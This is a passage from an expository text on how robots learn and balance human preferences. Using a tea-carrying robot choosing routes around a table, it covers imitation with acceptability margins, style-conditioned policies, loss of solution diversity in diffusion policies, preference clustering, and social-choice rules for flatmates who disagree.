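| 24 seconds, 5 jolts | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The trip in the middle row is better than the demonstration in both respects and therefore acceptable, but its improvement in time is smaller than the margin. The margin helps the result carry over to demonstrations the robot has not seen. The fastest trip may not be acceptable, because the resident may care more about jolts than time.

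The algorithm samples trajectories from the robot's current policy, calculates their subdominance and adjusts the policy to reduce it. Once the robot beats a demonstration by the margin on some feature, that demonstration stops influencing how it learns that feature. The algorithm therefore stops learning from poor demonstrations without needing a model of human error. Shah and colleagues also compare short portions of trajectories, so the robot can learn from a good stretch of a bad demonstration. In the practical version, they start the robot from a random point in the demonstration and compare the two trajectories from there.

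In reported experiments with human and artificial demonstrations, the method had much higher rates of guaranteed acceptability than existing imitation methods, with competitive true returns. The guarantee requires that the list of features include everything the person cares about, and that less of each feature always be better or at least no worse. The robot must also beat the demonstration on every feature, which may be impossible if the person was already good at the task.

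Whether the robot follows the resident's preference depends on the list of features. If she demonstrates route B and the list contains only time and jolts, the robot can beat her demonstration by taking route A quickly and smoothly. That trip is acceptable by the method's standard, although she would have preferred B. Adding closeness to the window as a cost feature would rule out A, which passes nearer the window than she did. But the designer would need to know that the window matters, and a faster trip past the sofa would still satisfy the guarantee, while a slow trip through the hall would not.

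## Representing the preference as an input to the policy

A designer can also leave the choice of route open until somebody uses the robot. The robot then learns a single policy

π(a | s, θ)

which gives the probability of action a in state s for a given value of the style variable θ. In the cup example, θ = 0 could mean route A and θ = 1 route B. The robot learns both routes during training, and the resident can switch between them without retraining it.

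θ stays fixed for a whole trip, so it can also replace memory, as strategy labels could for the robot that should pass every table on the same side.

### What happens without a style variable

Suppose a robot learns by copying demonstrations, half of which follow route A and half route B. The simplest method trains a network to predict the demonstrated action with the smallest squared error. Say that route A passes the table at position 0 and route B at position 1. If the network predicts position x, its average error is

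½x² + ½(1 − x)²

This is smallest at x = 0.5, so the robot drives into the table. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) explains that the average of several valid actions is typically not valid. A style variable removes the problem, because every demonstration with θ = 0 passes at position 0 and every one with θ = 1 passes at position 1. Even the simplest method can then learn both routes if the labels are right.

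Generative policies avoid averaging in another way. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a movement remains. Designers train its network to predict the noise they have added to demonstrated actions. Different starting noise should lead to different movements, so the policy could in principle keep both routes.

A policy trained on demonstrations of two equally good solutions often uses only one. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained ten policies on a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. The block starts half a turn from its target, so turning it clockwise or anticlockwise works equally well. They paired every demonstration with its mirror image so that the two directions were exactly balanced. On average, each policy still chose its more common direction in 97.6% of runs, and eight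 of the ten never used the other direction in 50 runs. Different policies settled on different directions, so the task's geometry cannot explain the result.

The cup routes illustrate the cause that Zhang and colleagues propose. If the noise at the table has a standard deviation of 1, a noisy position of 0.8 has only a 57% probability of coming from route B, so the best prediction is still close to the middle. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the probability is 99.9%. An ideal network's prediction would therefore move from the average to one of the two routes as the noise decreases. At the noise level where the two pushing directions begin to separate, the trained networks responded to the difference only 5.6% as strongly as an ideal network would.

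Zhang and colleagues' remedy changes only how training pairs actions with noise. It matches the actions in each batch to the noise samples to minimize the total distance between them, whereas the pairing is normally random. This ties each way of doing the task to its own region of the noise. In three simulated tasks with two solutions, the method multiplied the less common solution's share by 6.0 to 14.6.

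*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) points to the data as another cause. Datasets record one action for each history of observations, and a robot's camera rarely captures the same image twice, so a large network can memorise which action went with which image. The cup robot might then choose its route by matching the kitchen's lighting to the lighting in a demonstration.

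Further training can also remove a route. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning kept task success high in its *Avoid* task but eliminated all variety, probably because it favoured shorter trajectories. Both solutions survived in its *Reach* task. The cup robot would be at risk of losing route B, since route A earns 0.2 more.

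Common benchmarks would not reveal these losses. Datres and colleagues found that the same observation rarely has several valid actions in standard simulated tasks, and that plain regression remained competitive on those tasks. A policy can therefore score well on them without keeping several solutions.

Even a policy that reproduced both routes perfectly would satisfy the resident only half the time, because the starting noise determines the route and does not depend on her preference.

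### What the style variable can be

Three forms of θ are common.

| Form of θ | How designers train the policy | How a new person sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on objectives | The robot practises under many different weights and receives them as an input | By choosing numbers, answering comparisons or describing a wish that a language model translates |
| Learned code | An encoder compresses each demonstration into a few numbers, from which the policy has to reproduce it | By giving one demonstration, or by picking a value |
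| Sentence | The robot copies demonstrations that come with written descriptions | By saying or typing what she wants |

A learned code needs no labels, but it must carry enough information. Datres and colleagues prove that, to reproduce K equally common solutions without error, a code must carry at least ln K nats of information beyond what the state already reveals. For routes A and B, this is 0.69 nats, or one bit. Designers often add a penalty that pulls the codes towards a standard distribution, so that the robot can later draw a code without seeing a demonstration. A stronger penalty reduces the information the code can carry. If that information falls too far below one bit, the code can't reliably distinguish the routes, and the policy may average them again.

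### Navigation with adjustable weights

de Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz (2024), in *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, trained a wheeled robot in simulation to drive past a person to a goal 6 to 12 metres away. The reward has four parts:

- The core reward gives 125 points for each metre of progress and subtracts 1,000 for a collision. Its weight is always 1.
- The distance reward subtracts up to 10 points per step when the robot is within two metres of the person.
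- The efficiency reward subtracts 10 points per step.
- The demonstration reward subtracts up to 10 points per step for movements unlike a demonstrated pattern.

The style variable contains the last three parts' weights, which add up to 1. For the demonstration reward, the researchers designed one distinctive path, in which the robot approaches the person, circles them at a distance of one metre and then heads for the goal. They ran it with 1,000 random obstacle arrangements and trained a policy to copy it. As in REPRESENT, they then added increasing noise to that policy and learned a reward that ranks less noisy trips higher.

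Several simulated robots train at once, each with weights from a different part of the range. One network predicts the future reward for each objective separately. The algorithm multiplies these predictions by the current weights to score an action, and adjusts the policy towards actions with high scores.

de Heuvel and colleagues tested 33 settings of the weights with 100 trips each, and the robot reached the goal on all 3,300 without a collision. They compared it with a standard algorithm that received the same weights but combined the rewards into one number before learning from them. Two versions of this baseline succeeded on 45.4% and 54.5% of trips. The weights also changed the robot's style as intended. With full weight on distance, its closest approach to the person averaged 1.18 metres, compared with 0.64 metres for a policy trained only on the core reward.

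Few residents would know what a weight of 0.7 on distance means. The 2026 version, *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues), lets people describe what they want in everyday language. The system works in three steps.

1. A model that interprets images describes what the robot's camera shows, including the type of room, the lighting, the objects and whether anyone is present.
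2. A language model turns the person's request into a written rule with the conditions under which it applies, such as keeping away from people in the kitchen. It stores the rule and changes or deletes older rules that conflict with it.
3. Another language model selects the rules that fit the current scene and converts them into four weights between 0 and 1, for efficiency, distance from obstacles, distance from people and speed.

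Sethuraman and colleagues ran a real robot in an office, a home kitchen and a supermarket, five times per condition. Asking the robot to stay far from people increased its average distance from them in all three places. The results from the home also show that a weight can affect behavior its name doesn't describe.

| Request in the home | Average speed | Average distance from the person | Path length |
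|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 m/s | 1.42 m | 3.26 m |
| Stay far from people | 0.09 m/s | 2.01 m | 3.88 m |
| Be efficient | 0.09 m/s | 1.94 m | 2.96 m |

The efficient setting produced the shortest path, but dividing path length by speed gives a trip of about 33 seconds, compared with 14 seconds when nobody had made a request. The robot also stayed almost as far from the person as it did when somebody had asked for distance.

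The system is also slow to react. The three steps take about 19 seconds in total, and at 0.2 metres per second the robot covers 3.8 metres in that time, which is longer than most of these trips. The robot keeps driving safely under the old weights in the meantime, but a new preference may not take effect until the next trip.

### A learned code for touch

With weights, the designer must name every objective in advance. In *TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues, 2026), the robot instead learns a style variable from demonstrations. This variable is separate from the task and describes, for example, how hard a robot arm presses when it wipes a table or how tightly it pulls a T-shirt while folding it with a person.

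An encoder reads a whole demonstration and compresses it into one number, z. The policy receives z and the current state and has to reproduce the demonstrated actions. Training minimises

copying error + c × average of (|zᵢ − zⱼ| − k·d(ξᵢ, ξⱼ))²

where d(ξᵢ, ξⱼ) is the average distance between two demonstrations at matching moments, k is a scale that the robot learns, and c sets the importance of the second term. This term makes differences in z proportional to differences in behaviour.

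Suppose the cup robot has three demonstrations, with the cup 0, 10 and 20 cm above the usual height, and k is 0.05 per centimetre. Codes of 0, 0.5 and 1 give a second term of zero. With codes of 0, 0.9 and 1, the difference between codes is off by 0.4 for two of the three pairs, and the term is 0.107. The policy could copy all three demonstrations equally well with either set. But if somebody asks for a medium height and the robot sets z to 0.5, with the uneven codes it would carry the cup about 5.6 cm above the usual height instead of 10, assuming that the height changes evenly between codes.

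For a new user, a language model chooses z. It receives the range of codes, the current value, a description of the style at each end and the user's request. The designers set the step sizes in its instructions, at about 10–20% of the range for "slightly more" and 30–40% for "much more". The model infers the direction and strength of the change from the user's words.

Robledo and colleagues used 30 demonstrations of wiping at five heights in simulation and 15 of folding at three levels of tightness on a real arm. The baseline policies, which take a sentence directly as input, differed in how many of the demonstrated styles had written labels, while TacStyle needed labels only for the two extremes. The researchers then requested seven wiping styles and five folding styles, some of them absent from the training data, and measured how far the arm's positions were from those of the requested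 style.

TacStyle had the lowest error in both tasks. The baselines came close only when every demonstrated style had labels, and those with labels for just the two extremes did worst. Leaving out the proportionality term made little difference to wiping but clearly increased the error in folding. When the researchers repeatedly asked for a slightly looser fold, TacStyle loosened it each time. The sentence-based policies soon settled on one tightness, which was similar whether the researchers asked for looser or tighter folds.

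These results concern preferences on a continuous scale, and the method would work less well for routes A and B. If z is 0 for A and 1 for B, a request for something in between sets z to 0.5, and a smooth policy could steer towards the table. Datres and colleagues describe a related limit for policies that turn noise into actions. To cover two separate solutions, such a policy must either switch very sharply at some point or produce some actions between them.

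### Sentences as the style variable

A sentence is the easiest style variable for a person to set. Li and colleagues tested whether robots follow it. They used vision-language-action models, which take camera images and text and produce movements, and gave each model a prompt that stated the task and the preference. The benchmark's 37 preferences fall into three groups:

- The 8 motion preferences concern the path or speed, such as moving higher, slowing down or keeping away from the stove.
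- The 14 skill preferences concern how the robot performs one step, such as pushing an object instead of picking it up.
- The 15 user profiles concern which object or place the robot chooses, for example for somebody who prefers sweet drinks or smaller objects.

Some of these only loosely count as solution preferences. A profile that specifies a double portion arguably changes the task, and a preference for throwing objects instead of placing them could easily lower task return.

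Li and colleagues report how often the robot completes the task, along with a satisfaction score. Each run receives a mark of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1 for how well it follows the preference, and the mark counts only if the task succeeds. The table gives the average satisfaction for π0.5, the strongest of the six models before any preference training.

| Training of π0.5 | Motion | Skill | User profile |
|---|---|---|---|
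| No preference training | 24.4% | 25.0% | 19.1% |
| Demonstrations with preferences | 85.4% | 76.7% | 85.2% |
| The same, mixed with ordinary demonstrations | 66.1% | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| Demonstrations with preferences, tested in unseen layouts | 43.4% | 26.9% | 20.6% |

Without preference training, the model completed 97.5% of the tasks with motion preferences and all of those with skill preferences, but it largely ignored the preferences, and its successful runs scored only ¼ on average for following them. Preference training on demonstrations fixed most of this problem in familiar scenes. Mixing in ordinary demonstrations improved results for two of the preference groups but worsened them for motion preferences. It also raised satisfaction from 42.6% to 70.1% when the prompt only hinted at the preference.

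The drop in unseen layouts comes more from failing the task than from ignoring the preference. Overall success there fell from 85.0% to 37.5%. The average satisfaction among successful runs (satisfaction divided by success) fell much less, from 0.97 to 0.76, so the robot usually still followed the preference when it completed the task.

Stating a preference in a sentence takes the user almost no effort if the robot has already learned that preference. For a new preference, Li and colleagues estimate about 20 minutes of manual work for roughly five tasks, after which their system generates demonstrations automatically. The robot must then train on these demonstrations.

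### When a code mixes style with skill

An encoder keeps whatever helps the policy copy a demonstration, including the demonstrator's mistakes. Suppose a skilled teacher demonstrates route A, and a clumsy one demonstrates route B and spills some tea each time. The code for route B will then also represent spilling. If a resident selects that code because she prefers route B, the robot will take the route but also spill tea, and it would still pass a test that checks only the route.

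TacStyle's main measure has this weakness. It compares arm positions, so a poor fold could score well if the arm was in the right place. Li and colleagues' two scores are better at separating style from skill, but readers need both. A satisfaction score of 25% alone could mean that the robot completed every task but mostly ignored the preference, or that it followed the preference perfectly but failed three out of four tasks.

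In a more direct test, both teachers would demonstrate both routes. The researchers could then change the code while keeping the route the same and count the spills. If the number of spills changes, the code contains skill as well as style, and they could look for a part of the code that affects only the route.

A policy that receives preferences as sentences can also learn what a combination of preferences means without learning what each one means on its own. Li and colleagues trained a model on one preference alone and on that preference combined with a second, then tested it on the second alone. The model completed the task in 37.5% of runs but never satisfied the preference.

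### Preferences that are hard to put into words

A sentence helps only if the resident can describe what she wants in words the robot can interpret. LIBERO-PeRM can't show how often people fail at this, because Li and colleagues included only preferences that language can express and a program can score. In TacStyle's tests, a language model with extra knowledge of the task wrote the requests, probably describing the styles more consistently than people would.

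Sethuraman and colleagues wrote down the right weights for 27 scenes and compared them with the weights their system produced from people's requests. The average error was 0.10 with Mistral Large 2.1, the best of four language models, and 0.44 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the worst. In a separate study, 24 people rated how easy the rules written by Mistral's model were to interpret, and the average score was 6.35 out of 7. The participants never saw a robot drive with the resulting weights, so they could judge whether the system had understood their words but not whether those words captured what they wanted.

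Researchers could test this by letting people choose a style without words, such as with a slider that changes the robot's movement as they watch. Each person would then describe the chosen style in a sentence, and the researchers would compare the value of θ that the robot derives from the sentence with the value set on the slider. Each person should also use the slider twice, since part of the difference would come from their own inconsistency.

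A person can also set θ without language, by answering a comparison or, in principle, by giving a demonstration that TacStyle's encoder maps to the code.

### Task return for every value of θ

The form π(a | s, θ) does not by itself keep the robot within the near-optimal set. If the designer includes demonstrations of route C, some value of θ will select the hall. Giving the core task a fixed weight does not guarantee near-optimal behaviour either. In de Heuvel and colleagues' reward, a robot with full weight on efficiency earns 1,125 points for covering nine metres and loses 10 points per step, at five steps per second. If the trip takes more than about 42 seconds, the robot would earn more by crashing immediately. This does not matter in an open room, where the robot needs only 18 seconds at top speed, but it could if furniture forced a long detour.

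Averages over many settings can hide such failures. The baseline that succeeded on 45.4% of trips never reached the goal when full weight was on efficiency or on the demonstrated pattern. The lowest success rate across settings is more informative than the average, because each resident uses only her own setting. The successful policy was also riskier at some settings, since it drove closer to obstacles when set to keep away from people.

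That policy's perfect score also has limits. Each of the 33 settings put weight on at most two of the three adjustable objectives, so the test did not cover residents who care about all three. And even if a setting had no failures in 100 trips, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

A designer can combine the style variable with the two-step rule. The robot tries each value of θ many times, estimates its task return, and offers the resident only the values whose return is within the slack. In the flat, the robot would no longer offer the setting for the hall. If θ is continuous, the designer can test only a sample of values and has to assume that those in between behave similarly. That assumption fails when a table stands between two good routes. The robot would also have to repeat the test in each new flat, because a setting that works in one layout may fail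 in another.

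## Preferences that differ within a group

A company with robots in 30 flats can use feedback from all its customers to serve each of them better, and each robot can behave differently. Three people who share a flat and one robot have to accept the same route. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) treats these as separate problems. More data helps with personalisation, but it does not settle a disagreement between flatmates, because the robot would still have to choose one route even if each person's values were known exactly.

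### Learning from many people to serve each one

The company can fit one reward to everybody's answers (pooling), one to each group of similar customers (clustering), or one to each customer (personalisation). *Don't Park There! Learning Socially-Appropriate Robot Parking Spots in the Home* (Bryant, Sadhwani and colleagues, 2026) used pooling to train a shared model of where a home robot may park.

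Suppose half of the 30 customers value each unit of distance from the window at about 0 and the other half at about 1. Within each half, the mean squared deviation from these values is 0.01. Each answer measures the customer's value with noise of variance 1. The table shows the expected squared error in a customer's estimated value if the company puts everyone in the right cluster.

| Answers per customer | One pooled model | Two clusters | One model per customer |
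|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.268 | 0.027 | 0.250 |
| 50 | 0.261 | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| 500 | 0.260 | 0.010 | 0.002 |

Pooling gives a value near 0.5 no matter how many answers the company collects, so every robot takes route B, which is wrong for the half of customers who don't mind the window. Shen, Yao and colleagues show in *MiCRo* that when answers come from a mixture of subgroups, a single reward has an error that no amount of data removes. More data can remove this error from personal models, but with four answers per customer they are hardly better than the pooled model. They start to outperform the clusters at about 93 answers per customer.

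Personalisation does not have to start from nothing. Park and colleagues write customer i's reward for a trajectory as

rᵢ(ξ) = ψ(ξ)·θᵢ

where ψ is a short list of features that the algorithm learns from everyone and θᵢ is the customer's own list of weights. A new customer then has to supply only enough answers to estimate a few weights. The theory assumes that existing customers differ in every direction that matters. If none of them cares about noise, ψ may leave noise out, and no choice of weights will suit a new customer who does care.

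Companies may also not know who gave which answer. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) use anonymous feedback to learn the main directions in which preferences differ. They then place each new user along these directions by asking as many questions as she will answer. They report competitive results on simulated control tasks with much less computation.

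To cluster customers, the company must judge which of them have similar preferences. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) identifies this as a central difficulty when the data are uneven. For example, if one customer has compared only A with C and another only B with C, they have answered none of the same questions.

### How PREC forms clusters

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical reason for having few policies. A maker of medical exoskeletons in the United States has to provide software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, which would be a heavy burden if every user had a different learned policy. The paper's method, PREC, lets the maker choose the number of clusters, K. Each user labels a few short trajectory segments as good or bad, and different users label different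 segments.

1. An encoder learns to summarise each state and action so that a separate network can predict the next change of state. It trains on everyone's trajectories without the labels, so mistaken labels can't affect it. The designers then freeze it.
2. Each cluster gets its own reward model, which turns the encoder's summary into a reward. The average reward over a segment determines the probability that the model gives to the label "good".
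3. The algorithm assigns each user to the cluster whose reward model best explains all her labels.
4. It retrains each reward model on the labels of its own users. Other users' labels also count, but with a weight of only 0.05.
5. After eight rounds of steps 3 and 4, ordinary reinforcement learning on the recorded data produces one policy per cluster.

Suppose a user has given five labels. The first cluster's model gave each label a probability of 0.7, and the second's gave each 0.5. Multiplying the five probabilities gives 0.168 for the first cluster and 0.031 for the second, so if both clusters were equally likely at the start, there is an 84% probability that she belongs to the first. Assignment and reward learning therefore improve together, whereas the box-holding robot learned its reward functions only after it had fixed the groups.

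The small weight in step 4 prevents overfitting in clusters with few members, but it also limits how well PREC can serve somebody with unusual tastes. If one of 30 users is alone in her cluster and all users give equally many labels, her labels have a total weight of 1 and those of the other 29 have a total weight of 1.45, so the others influence her reward more than she does.

Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking or running bodies. The 30 users were programs, each with its own weights on three features, such as energy efficiency, stable posture and regular gait. The next table shows how well several methods grouped the users from 50 labels each. The silhouette score is near 1 when each user is far closer to its own cluster than to any other, and near 0 when the clusters overlap.

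| Method | 2 clusters | 3 clusters | 5 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| A separate network per user, then grouping | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Grouping by which segments users liked | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Estimating weights on the true features, then grouping | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

PREC's lead is negligible with two clusters and large with five. Unlike PREC, the method in the fourth row was given the three features that determined the users' labels, but it still did worse. It had to estimate each user's weights before grouping the users, and 50 labels seem to be too few for that.

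The researchers then measured how much each user liked the policy for her cluster, on a scale from 0 to 1. They reported the mean, the mean for the worst-off 30%, and the geometric mean, which falls when satisfaction is unequal. PREC with three or five clusters was generally at or near the top on all three measures, including when noise altered 16% or 28% of the labels. With a one-legged body, they also varied the number of labels per user. With 10 to 50 labels, PREC was well ahead of pooled and individual models overall, although the pooled policy was at or near the top for the worst-off users. With 500 labels, individual models had the highest mean and geometric mean, much as in the example with 30 customers.

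Some absolute scores were low. With a four-legged body, users' satisfaction averaged 0.468 overall and 0.165 among the worst-off 30%. A comparison that removed parts of the method lists a geometric mean of 0.421 and an ordinary mean of 0.413. One of these is presumably an error, because a geometric mean can't exceed the ordinary mean of the same numbers.

PREC has no separate task return, so nothing keeps a cluster's policy within the near-optimal set. A designer could test each policy against the slack, as with the values of a style variable. This would take five checks with five clusters and 30 with personal policies.

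### Three residents and one robot

Ana, Ben and Carla share a flat. The table shows each route's overall value to each of them, in units of task return.

| Resident | Route A | Route B | Route C | A compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10.8 | 9.8 | 7.0 | +1 |
| Ben | 10.8 | 9.8 | 7.0 | +1 |
| Carla | 5.8 | 9.8 | 7.0 | −4 |

A majority prefers route A, but route B has the higher sum, 29.4 against 27.4. The robot can't take a path midway between the two, because that path leads into the table.

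A designer may fit one reward to all the residents' comparisons. If each resident always picks the route they value more, A wins two thirds of the comparisons between A and B. With β = 1, the fitted reward for A is higher by ln 2, or about 0.69, so a robot that maximises it takes route A on every trip, even though a third of the answers favoured B. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that optimisation can amplify biases in this way. The size of Carla's loss, 4, does not affect the result, because she would have given the same answers if she had preferred B by only 0.1.

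In 2023, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which rule the designer has adopted without noticing. They call anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input hidden context, and who is answering is one example. With unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs of options, the fitted reward ranks the options by their Borda count:

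Borda count of a = average probability that a wins against another option

With only two routes, the fitted reward favours the one that wins more comparisons. With more options, the result can depend on which others the designer includes. Suppose the robot also asks about route C and a version of C with a pointless stop, worth 6.9 to everyone. Carla prefers both of these to route A. Route A now wins two thirds of its comparisons with each of the other three, an average of 67%. Route B wins a third of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with the other two, an average of 78%. The fitted reward therefore favours B, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B and neither added route is anyone's favourite.

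Ana can reverse this by pretending that B is her least favourite. B's average then falls to 56%, and A wins again. If Ben does the same, routes A and C tie at 67%, and the robot may end up in the hall. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count is known to reward such misreporting.

Inconsistent answers also change the result. If all three residents follow the Boltzmann model with β = 1, Ana and Ben each pick A over B 73% of the time and Carla does so 2% of the time. Route A then wins only 49.3% of the comparisons, and the fitted reward narrowly favours B. The comparisons partly reflect how strongly Carla feels, because she makes fewer mistakes than the others. With β = 10, this information is lost and A wins again. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, so the designer can't rely on this effect.

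They also offer a way to detect the problem, which is to learn a range of values for each option instead of a single value. A wide range is a sign of hidden context. They tried this on comparisons of chatbot answers, in which people had judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answers themselves explained 0.89 and 0.77 of the variation in the separate sets and 0.53 in the combined set. But the range also widens when a single person answers erratically. If the robot records who gave each answer, it can tell whether three residents disagree with one another or are each inconsistent.

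More recent methods train several reward models on the mixed data. *PrefMoE* handles conflicting labels from crowd workers on the same pair of robot trajectories by combining several specialised models, with weights that depend on the trajectory. This makes predictions more robust, but the result is still a single reward, so the designer must still decide whether Carla's objection should outweigh the other two.

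### Rules for a shared choice

A designer who wants to choose openly has several rules available. They differ in what they assume about comparing one person's feelings with another's.

| Rule | Result for the three residents | What it compares between people |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | A | nothing beyond which route each prefers |
| Highest sum | B | the size of gains and losses |
| Best for the worst-off | B | how well off each person is |
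| Alternation by head count | A on two trips in three | nothing beyond which route each prefers |
| Alternation with equal losses | A on one trip in five | the size of gains and losses |
| Stochastic dominance | keeps A's initial share of trips | nothing beyond each person's ranking |

The sum is reliable only if everyone uses the same scale. If Carla tends to use big numbers, and her 4 is equivalent to 1.5 on the others' scale, the corrected sum favours A by 0.5. The rule also encourages everyone to exaggerate. Park and colleagues address this by attaching a cost to people's reports, set so that honesty is each person's best strategy. In a standard scheme, a resident whose report changes the outcome pays the amount the others lose from the change. Carla's report moves the robot from A to B, which makes Ana and Ben worse off by 2 in total, so she pays 2. The payment is worthwhile if she really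 gains 4, but not if she gains 1.5 and claims 4. It is less clear what form the payment would take among flatmates.

The worst-off rule can be applied without a common scale for gains, but only if we can identify who is worst off. Carla values route A at only 5.8, so the rule selects B. If she were happier with the robot in general, and valued A at 15.8 and B at 19.8, she would still prefer B by 4 points, but Ana and Ben would be the worst off and the rule would select A.

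Alternation by head count avoids these comparisons but gives Carla's large loss no extra weight. If p is the share of trips on route A, Ana and Ben each lose 1 − p compared with always taking A, and Carla loses 4p compared with always taking B. Setting p = 0.2 makes the three losses equal. The appeal of alternation is that nobody loses every time, but it can't produce a higher total than always taking B, since each trip along A lowers the total by 2.

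Under stochastic dominance, the robot makes only changes that no one could object to. *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) defines a new policy as dominating the old one for a person if its average reward is at least as high under every reward function that fits her ranking. The robot may move probability from one solution to another whenever every person ranks the second at least as high. Suppose it starts by taking A, B and C on 40%, 40% and 20% of trips. All three residents prefer B to C, so it can move the whole 20% from C to B. It can't move any of it to A, because Carla would rather have the hall, and it can't move anything between A and B. The final shares are 40% for A and 60% for B, but a robot that had started with A on every trip would keep taking A. The rule doesn't require comparing how strongly people hold their preferences,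 but it favours whatever the robot did before.

### A robot experiment with two rankers

Farajzadeh and colleagues tested their rule on Point Bot, a simulated robot that moves across a plane to a goal. Two rankers judged its trips. Both preferred shorter trips, but ranker 2 also wanted the robot to avoid certain grey regions, which ranker 1 did not care about. The initial policy copied demonstrations that reflected both preferences.

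The algorithm samples a set of trips and goes through the rankers in random order. For each ranker, it moves probability to her best trip from any trips that every ranker considers worse than that one. It then trains the policy towards the resulting probabilities.

The researchers compared this with two other methods. One maximised a weighted combination of the rankers' true rewards, which a real robot would not have access to. The other, self-play preference optimisation, learned directly from pairwise judgements. The table gives the improvement over the initial policy, in standard deviations of that policy's reward.

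| Method | Ranker 1 | Ranker 2 | Equal mixture of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined true rewards | 0.843 | −0.404 | 0.549 |
| Self-play | 1.800 | −0.223 | 1.772 |
| Stochastic dominance | 0.620 | 0.438 | 1.090 |

Only stochastic dominance improved results for both rankers. Self-play did much better on the equal mixture but made results worse for ranker 2. The combined-reward policy used a single kind of route, and self-play seldom avoided the grey regions. The dominance policy sometimes avoided them, sometimes crossed them, and sometimes did something in between. The researchers also tried to pair 100 new trips with 100 old ones so that the new trip was better in each pair. With stochastic dominance, this worked for 100% of the pairs for ranker 1 and 98.8% for ranker 2, so training nearly reached the theoretical guarantee.

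This is one simulated task with two artificial rankers, and it suits the rule well. The robot wandered under its initial policy, and both rankers ranked shorter trips higher, so they agreed on many changes. Near-optimal solutions already include most improvements of that sort. The remaining changes are mostly ones people disagree about, and in those cases the rule leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged.

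### What near-optimality changes

The residents can disagree about which near-optimal route to take without much risk to the task. With a slack of 0.5, mixing near-optimal routes lowers the average return by at most 0.5 per trip. Taking A on one trip in five gives an average of 9.84, compared with 10.0 for always taking A. If the disagreement were between A and the hall, each trip through the hall would lower the return by 3.

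Adapting to whoever is present sacrifices as little task performance as alternation and can be better for the group. Suppose Carla is out for half of the trips and doesn't mind what the robot does while she is away. If the robot takes A when she is out and B when she is home, Ana and Ben each gain 1 on half the trips compared with always taking B, and nobody loses. If Carla is always home, alternating with A on one trip in five lowers the sum by an average of 0.4 per trip. But adapting requires the robot to recognise who is in the flat, and it doesn't help when all three are home.

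Both approaches make the robot harder to predict. Someone carrying a hot pan across the room wants to know which side of the table the robot will pass on. If it chooses at random with equal odds, she will guess wrong half the time. If it alternates by day, residents who know the timetable can mostly predict its path, but their guests can't. The experiments with PREC and Point Bot can't measure how much this matters, because their scripted users only scored or ranked movements and never had to walk around the robot.

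### When one resident's route burdens another

Suppose Carla works nights and sleeps by the window during the day. Route A brings Ana and Ben their tea slightly sooner but wakes Carla. A robot that follows the majority still takes A, and so does one that adapts to the person who ordered the tea, because Carla is asleep and has ordered nothing. To let her sleep, a robot would have to consider everyone the trip affects. In a study of 90 students in Mexico, described on Mila's page for Rachel Ruddy (2026), judgements of what a home robot may do depended on roles and relationships, and could differ between a robot's primary and secondary users.

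Alternation also works badly here. If the robot makes ten trips during the day and takes A on one in five, it wakes Carla twice, and the first time may already have ruined her sleep. The one-in-five calculation assumed that each trip along A does the same harm regardless of the others. Using A for one whole day in five would at least leave her four undisturbed days.

Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, let the robot weigh people's reasons. They illustrate the method with a robot that gives frailty tests to older adults, where a caregiver and a patient may disagree. Each reason has a score between 0 and 1 and either supports or attacks an option, and all options start with the same score. If E is the total support for an option minus the total attack on it, an option that starts at 0.5 ends up with a strength of

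0.5 ± 0.5·E²/(1 + E²)

with a plus sign if E is positive and a minus sign otherwise. Say that "the tea arrives sooner" scores 0.2 for each of Ana and Ben, and "it wakes me" scores 0.8. For route A, E is −0.4 and the strength is 0.43, so the robot takes B, which stays at 0.5. When it notices that Carla is out, it drops her reason, A rises to 0.57, and it takes A. The residents can see why it changed its route, which makes the change easier to predict. In a tie, the robot can ask them or take the most efficient option.

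But the scores now have to compare different people's interests, as the common scale did in the sum. If every reason scored 0.4, A would win with 0.57 even while Carla slept, so somebody has to decide that being woken matters more than waiting a few seconds for tea.

Letting a resident sleep is also probably a requirement that the designer left out, like keeping hot tea away from the baby's cot, rather than one side of a conflict of preferences. If the task reward subtracted 4 for waking somebody, route A would have a return of 6.0 when Carla was asleep. Route B would have the best return, 9.8, and would be the only near-optimal route with a slack of 0.5. The slack therefore protects Carla's sleep only if the task reward penalizes waking her.
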